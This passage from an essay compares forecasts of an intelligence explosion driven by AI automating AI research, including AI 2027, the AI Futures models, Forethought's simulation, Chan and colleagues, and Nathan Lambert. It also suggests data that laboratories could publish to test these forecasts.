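METR is more independent than Anthropic's own analysts, but not fully independent. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Its assessment is not entirely flattering to Anthropic, since METR found that the risk report the company published in August "overall understates" the acceleration.

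### Data that laboratories could publish

The available evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes these releases as patchy and the existing evidence as insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues list the figures that would help most.

Laboratories could disclose how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing. Outsiders can't calculate this for recent models because companies have published little about training computation since 2024. Laboratories could also disclose how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and how each part has changed. Outsiders could then tell whether a faster pace comes from better returns to research or from a surge in inputs. Anthropic must already track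 some of these figures. It reports that safety work received about 12 percent of the computing used for AI-driven research in one week of July, and it would need to measure the total to calculate that share.

Laboratories could also report how many of their technical advances came from AI, and how well agents improve real training runs with and without human help. These measures would be more informative than the share of code that AI writes, because one good idea can matter more than thousands of lines of code.

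The effect of a more capable model on research is the most uncertain factor, and measuring it would take an experiment. Laboratories could give randomly chosen teams different models and compare how much progress they make. They would need many teams to detect a 15 percent difference between two models one ECI point apart. But if each point raises research input by 15 percent, a gap of ten points should produce a fourfold difference, which even a small trial might detect. The trial would have to run long enough for the teams to finish real research, and the people judging their progress should not know which model each team had used.

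A laboratory could also find out how much experimental computing limits research by varying the labour and computing each team receives. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest using AI labour in place of human labour. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Their answers would be opinions, like those in the productivity polls, but would concern a whole team's progress.

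A company could publish its spending shares and the results of such trials without explaining which discoveries had made its research faster. This information would reveal much less about how the company trains its models than the evidence Anthropic redacted.

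## What forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume

Forecasters don't have most of this laboratory data, so they make assumptions instead. Some expect superintelligence about a year after AI takes over programming, while others expect no obvious acceleration. They disagree mainly about when research will stop needing people and how the pace of progress will change after that.

### AI 2027's milestones

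*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the calculation behind AI 2027, starts from a superhuman coder in March 2027 and assumes that training computation stops growing. With 5 percent of its computing, a company could run 30 agents of this AI for every human researcher, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research only five times faster, because people would still choose the experiments, interpret the results and wait for runs to finish. Their forecast therefore includes tasks that need humans, but they assume those tasks won't need humans for long. They see a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder can already replace the best human researchers. If it can't, they think people without AI would need about four years to build an AI that can. They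 guess about five years if the coder lacks something basic, such as the ability to learn from little data, because game-playing AI overcame several similar barriers in the decade after AlphaGo. With help from AI, their median estimate for getting from a superhuman coder to an AI that can replace the best researchers falls to about four months.

After this step no human-only tasks remain, and the speedup rises to 25 times, then 250 and finally 2,000. Speedups this large require several gains to multiply. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* gives an example in which AI chooses experiments 10 times better, learns 5 times more from each, avoids the bugs that waste half of them and uses 1/25 as much computing per experiment, which multiplies to a 2,500-fold gain.

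Kokotajlo and Lifland's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, but their 80 percent interval runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. They estimate that people without AI would need 95 years for the last step alone, with an interval from 2.4 years to a million years. They acknowledge that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

The steps are measured in years of human-only progress, and they add up to about 117 such years in 13 months. This measure assumes that the human researchers never hire anyone or get more chips. Real laboratories have more than doubled their staff each year, so the forecast pace is less than 100 times today's. By the standard equation, if staff kept growing 2.35-fold a year and nobody duplicated work (λ = 1), human researchers would make the same progress in between five and six years. With λ at 0.5, they would need about nine years.

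### The shift from coding to research judgement

The forecasters replaced their model in December 2025. With central parameter values, the old model had predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, while AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding in 2032. The date moved later mainly because the new model assumes smaller research speedups before AI automates all coding. The forecasters say this change in modelling moved their views more than new evidence about AI did. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is now an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

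After that milestone, better coding adds less and less to progress because computing power limits experiments. The main driver in the model is research judgement, which the forecasters call taste. If AI's judgement improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even with the same chips and no further gains in coding. If it doesn't, the acceleration can fade until the laboratory gets more computing power. Lifland gives a 30 percent chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within one year, and a 60 percent chance within three.

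*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) adds a simpler way to predict when the automated coder will arrive. It assumes that the speedup AI gives to coding, minus 1, keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current speedup of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speedup of 20 for the automated coder. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028.

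The current speedup is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats a speedup of 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on a METR study of software developers. Starting from that figure would push the forecast for the automated coder back by about two years. But METR (2026) warns that 30 to 50 percent of the developers it surveyed held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the study misses many of the tasks where AI helps most.

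The full model also assumes that no coding task will always need humans. The share of tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, and the forecasters set its upper limit above 100 percent because they consider it unrealistic that people would always be better at some important coding tasks. They may well be right about coding, but the model therefore cannot show whether acceleration would stop if some tasks always needed humans. Unlike earlier versions, the August version includes the time needed to train a new model before better algorithms become useful, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

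### Forethought's simulation of full automation

In August 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought simulated progress after AI had taken over all AI research. They used the scenario from the interviews with five researchers described earlier, in which 30 AI copies replace each employee and think 30 times as fast. They assumed that nobody pauses to understand the results, check safety or assess legal risk, and that the number of chips stays fixed. They also set the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and experimental computing to 1, so scarce computing slows progress but never caps it.

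Three uncertain quantities determine the outcome. Switching to AI researchers initially makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. The returns to research, r, determine whether the pace then rises or falls. Finally, software efficiency can improve by a factor of between a million and 10 quadrillion before it reaches its limits, and r falls steadily towards zero as software approaches them.

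| Progress at the recent pace | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

A year of progress here means a year of overall AI progress, about half of which has come from better software and half from more computing power. If the number of chips stays fixed, software has to supply all of the progress, so making three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before.

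The size of the initial jump could explain these results almost by itself. Davidson and Houlden draw it from a range of 2 to 32, with each doubling equally likely. About 60 percent of draws exceed 6, the speedup needed for three years of progress in one year, and about 17 percent exceed 20, the speedup needed for ten years of progress. A simulation in which the pace never changed after the jump would therefore give nearly the same one-year figures. Feedback makes some runs much faster and others slower, but these effects roughly cancel.

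The evidence for the jump is weak. When asked directly, the five researchers in the interviews expected overall progress to be about 5 times faster on average, but when asked about each source of speedup separately, they expected it to be about 14 times faster. Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers. They are more confident that progress could easily average more than 3 times its recent pace over a year, but would not reach 30 times without a major change in how AI works.

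### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues also start their calculation from full automation, but without an initial jump. Algorithmic efficiency at first doubles every 4.5 months, as it does now. Each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before, so after about a year and a half efficiency grows ten times as fast as today.

The calculation assumes that r stays at about 1.4, the historical average for three fields of AI research. It also uses a λ of 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Duplicated effort would put λ below 1. With the same r, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and more than three and a half years if λ is 0.5.

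The calculation leaves out hard-to-automate tasks, although Chan and colleagues list them as one of four frictions, along with diminishing returns, scarce computing or data, and slow processes such as training. They argue from theory, without data, that such tasks need not prevent an explosion. The calculation assumes that people stop being a bottleneck, so its tenfold figure isn't evidence that they will.

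They are more tentative about the timing of automation. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every three months or so, AI could do research projects that take people several months by mid-2028. They add that even full automation within a few years should be taken seriously.

### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects people to remain the bottleneck. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), he accepts that AI has become central to building better AI, but he expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. He argues that an explosion requires a loop that runs by itself, produces bigger improvements each time and doesn't lose efficiency, and he names three sources of such loss.

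The research that AI can automate is too narrow to keep progress accelerating, because agents are good at raising one score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert says that over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially when the model must not get worse at other tasks.

Extra agents also help less and less. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, and some can make good use of 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem, and expects the final limits to be the judgement of a few top researchers and the time to run experiments.

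The last source of loss is organisational. Leaders of AI companies have to decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing, and Lambert doubts that they will leave this to AI. He thinks this slows research only a little, but that better models will never remove the delay.

These losses are real, but they don't imply linear progress. A loop can lose a lot of efficiency in every round and still accelerate, as long as the remaining gains outweigh the growing difficulty of research. The standard equation already includes losses from duplicated work and harder ideas, yet progress in it still accelerates whenever r is above 1. Lambert doesn't estimate the size of the losses he describes, so his argument makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out.

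Lambert's strongest claim is that human judgement will remain scarce. The rejected papers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues support this claim. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which one of the AI Futures forecasters mentions, count against it, because Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging experiments whose outcomes a machine can check. Lambert could reply that research directions are much harder to check than single experiments.

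### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

Lambert's first objection does not rule out the feedback loop, because AI may not have to be good at everything to speed up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, better algorithms must keep improving them by enough.

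Suppose three successive doublings of algorithmic efficiency take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and add 10, 6 and 3.6 points to the score on a test of broad ability. Algorithmic progress is then accelerating, but the score rises more slowly with each doubling, by 0.83, 0.67 and then 0.53 points a month.

Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term. They expect it mainly where a machine can check results quickly, as in programming, mathematics and games, and expect slow progress in messier work. But narrow progress could also speed up other work. An AI used only to raise a benchmark score might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, which would help it with almost any job.

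AI may also improve only some of the algorithms used to train a model, in which case progress would speed up only temporarily. Suppose training a model takes 100 units of computing, 50 for each of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. If it doubles the efficiency of that process three times, the total falls to 75, then 62.5, then 56.25. Overall efficiency rises by 33 percent, then 20 percent, then 11 percent, and the total can never fall below 50. Amdahl's law applies here too, but the limit comes from an algorithm that AI can't improve, not from a task that needs a person.

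A spurt can also end because an algorithm is close to its limit. If the code that runs calculations on the chips already achieves half the possible speed, AI can at most double that speed. Progress would pick up again if AI learned to improve the other process, so a slowdown after a spurt wouldn't show that the acceleration had ended permanently.

### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

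| Forecast | Human-only tasks | Unit of progress | How gains compound | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and Lifland | People choose experiments at first, but AI soon does this too | Years of work by a fixed number of people | Speedup rises from 5 to 2,000 | About one year from superhuman coder to superintelligence |
| AI Futures Project, later model | AI eventually does all coding and matches the best human judgement | Training computation, adjusted for better algorithms | Accelerates if judgement improves faster than ideas get harder | Anything from a takeoff within months to a fizzle |
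| Forethought | None from the start | Years of overall progress at the recent pace | Large initial jump, then r between 0.4 and 3.6, falling towards zero | About 60% chance of three years' progress in one |
| Chan and colleagues | None in the calculation | Growth rate of algorithmic efficiency | r stays at about 1.4 | Tenfold pace within about 1.5 years of full automation |
| Lambert, in Interconnects | Judgement and control of resources remain human | None stated | Losses grow as agents multiply | Closer to linear than exponential |
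| Cunningham and colleagues | Some may remain | Points on the ECI | Feedback currently too weak to sustain acceleration, but strengthening | Growth spurts, with narrow acceleration more likely than broad |

Some of these forecasts differ less than they seem to. Lambert expects linear progress but doesn't say in which measure. If he means the ECI, he is predicting only that progress won't speed up, since steady exponential growth in training computation and algorithmic efficiency has produced linear progress on that index for years. If he means algorithmic efficiency itself, he is predicting a severe slowdown.

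The word "explosion" causes similar confusion. Chan and colleagues use it for progress that compresses years into months or less. Three years of progress in four months would clearly qualify, and Forethought's simulation gives that a 40 percent chance. If three years of progress in one year also counted, the same simulation would give 60 percent. If an explosion required infinite growth, as it does for Cunningham and colleagues, the simulation would give zero, because it limits how good software can become.

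AI 2027 and Forethought's simulation also define years of progress differently, so 117 years in the first can't be compared with 10 years in the second. Forethought's rough conversion gives a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would be faster than AI 2027's median scenario.

Other disagreements are about facts. AI 2027 says fully automated coding makes research five times as fast. A commenter on Lambert's earlier Interconnects essay, *State of play of AI progress*, expects an explosion but thinks research would be only three times as fast, and presumes that Lambert's estimate would also be below five. Laboratories could narrow the range of estimates by giving some teams much more AI coding labour than others. They could also test how many agents a researcher can usefully direct, how quickly AI's judgement improves with each model, and whether an algorithm that speeds up coding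 models helps equally with work that nobody can score automatically.

No experiment today can show how much AI research would gain from judgement far better than the best human's. The later milestones of AI 2027 depend on this gain, but a commenter who is sympathetic to the forecast says that the forecast hardly argues for it.

### The forecasts against 2025 and 2026

In August 2026, the AI 2027 forecasters graded their own predictions and estimated that AI had progressed 70 to 90 percent as fast as in their scenario. They were right that coding automation would dominate early 2026, but wrong that China would have brought its AI projects together by mid-year. They predicted AI's abilities more accurately than how much those abilities would help researchers. The speedup of AI research lagged well behind most of their other measures, partly because they now think the 2025 speedup was smaller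 than they had assumed.

METR's later finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before makes the gap look smaller. AI 2027 counts only software progress. Using the industry-wide growth rates from earlier, AI's part of the acceleration would mean software progress nearly three times as fast as without AI. AI 2027 expects it to be five times as fast when AI reaches the superhuman coder milestone. The estimate is very uncertain, but a speedup that large before coding is fully automated would be hard to reconcile with a forecast of little or no acceleration.

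Lambert predicted in 2025 that AI would make a great deal of progress but "it will not be an obvious acceleration". METR's finding counts against this, unless progress in 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. Lambert also asked why AI had made no discoveries despite all it knew, but the mathematical results of 2026 have made that question out of date. But he predicted in March 2026 that the year would feel like a huge step, and researchers at Anthropic still use AI mainly as an assistant, as he expected.

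The simulations by Forethought and by Chan and colleagues are harder to test, because no laboratory has reached the full automation they start from. They could also get the dates wrong even if they are right about the technology. The AI Futures forecasts now apply only if companies and governments let AI advance as fast as technically feasible, and Forethought assumes that nobody pauses for safety. Both conditions already failed in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI restricted its own models.

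In an August 2025 survey, Cunningham and colleagues report, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective computation would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8 percent. Effective computation is training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and the ECI rises in step with its logarithm. A version of that index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before at Anthropic since October 2025, so one company went a large part of the way to a tripling in about a year. But the index consists mostly of tasks that are easy to check, so an acceleration limited to such tasks would be expected to produce the same result.
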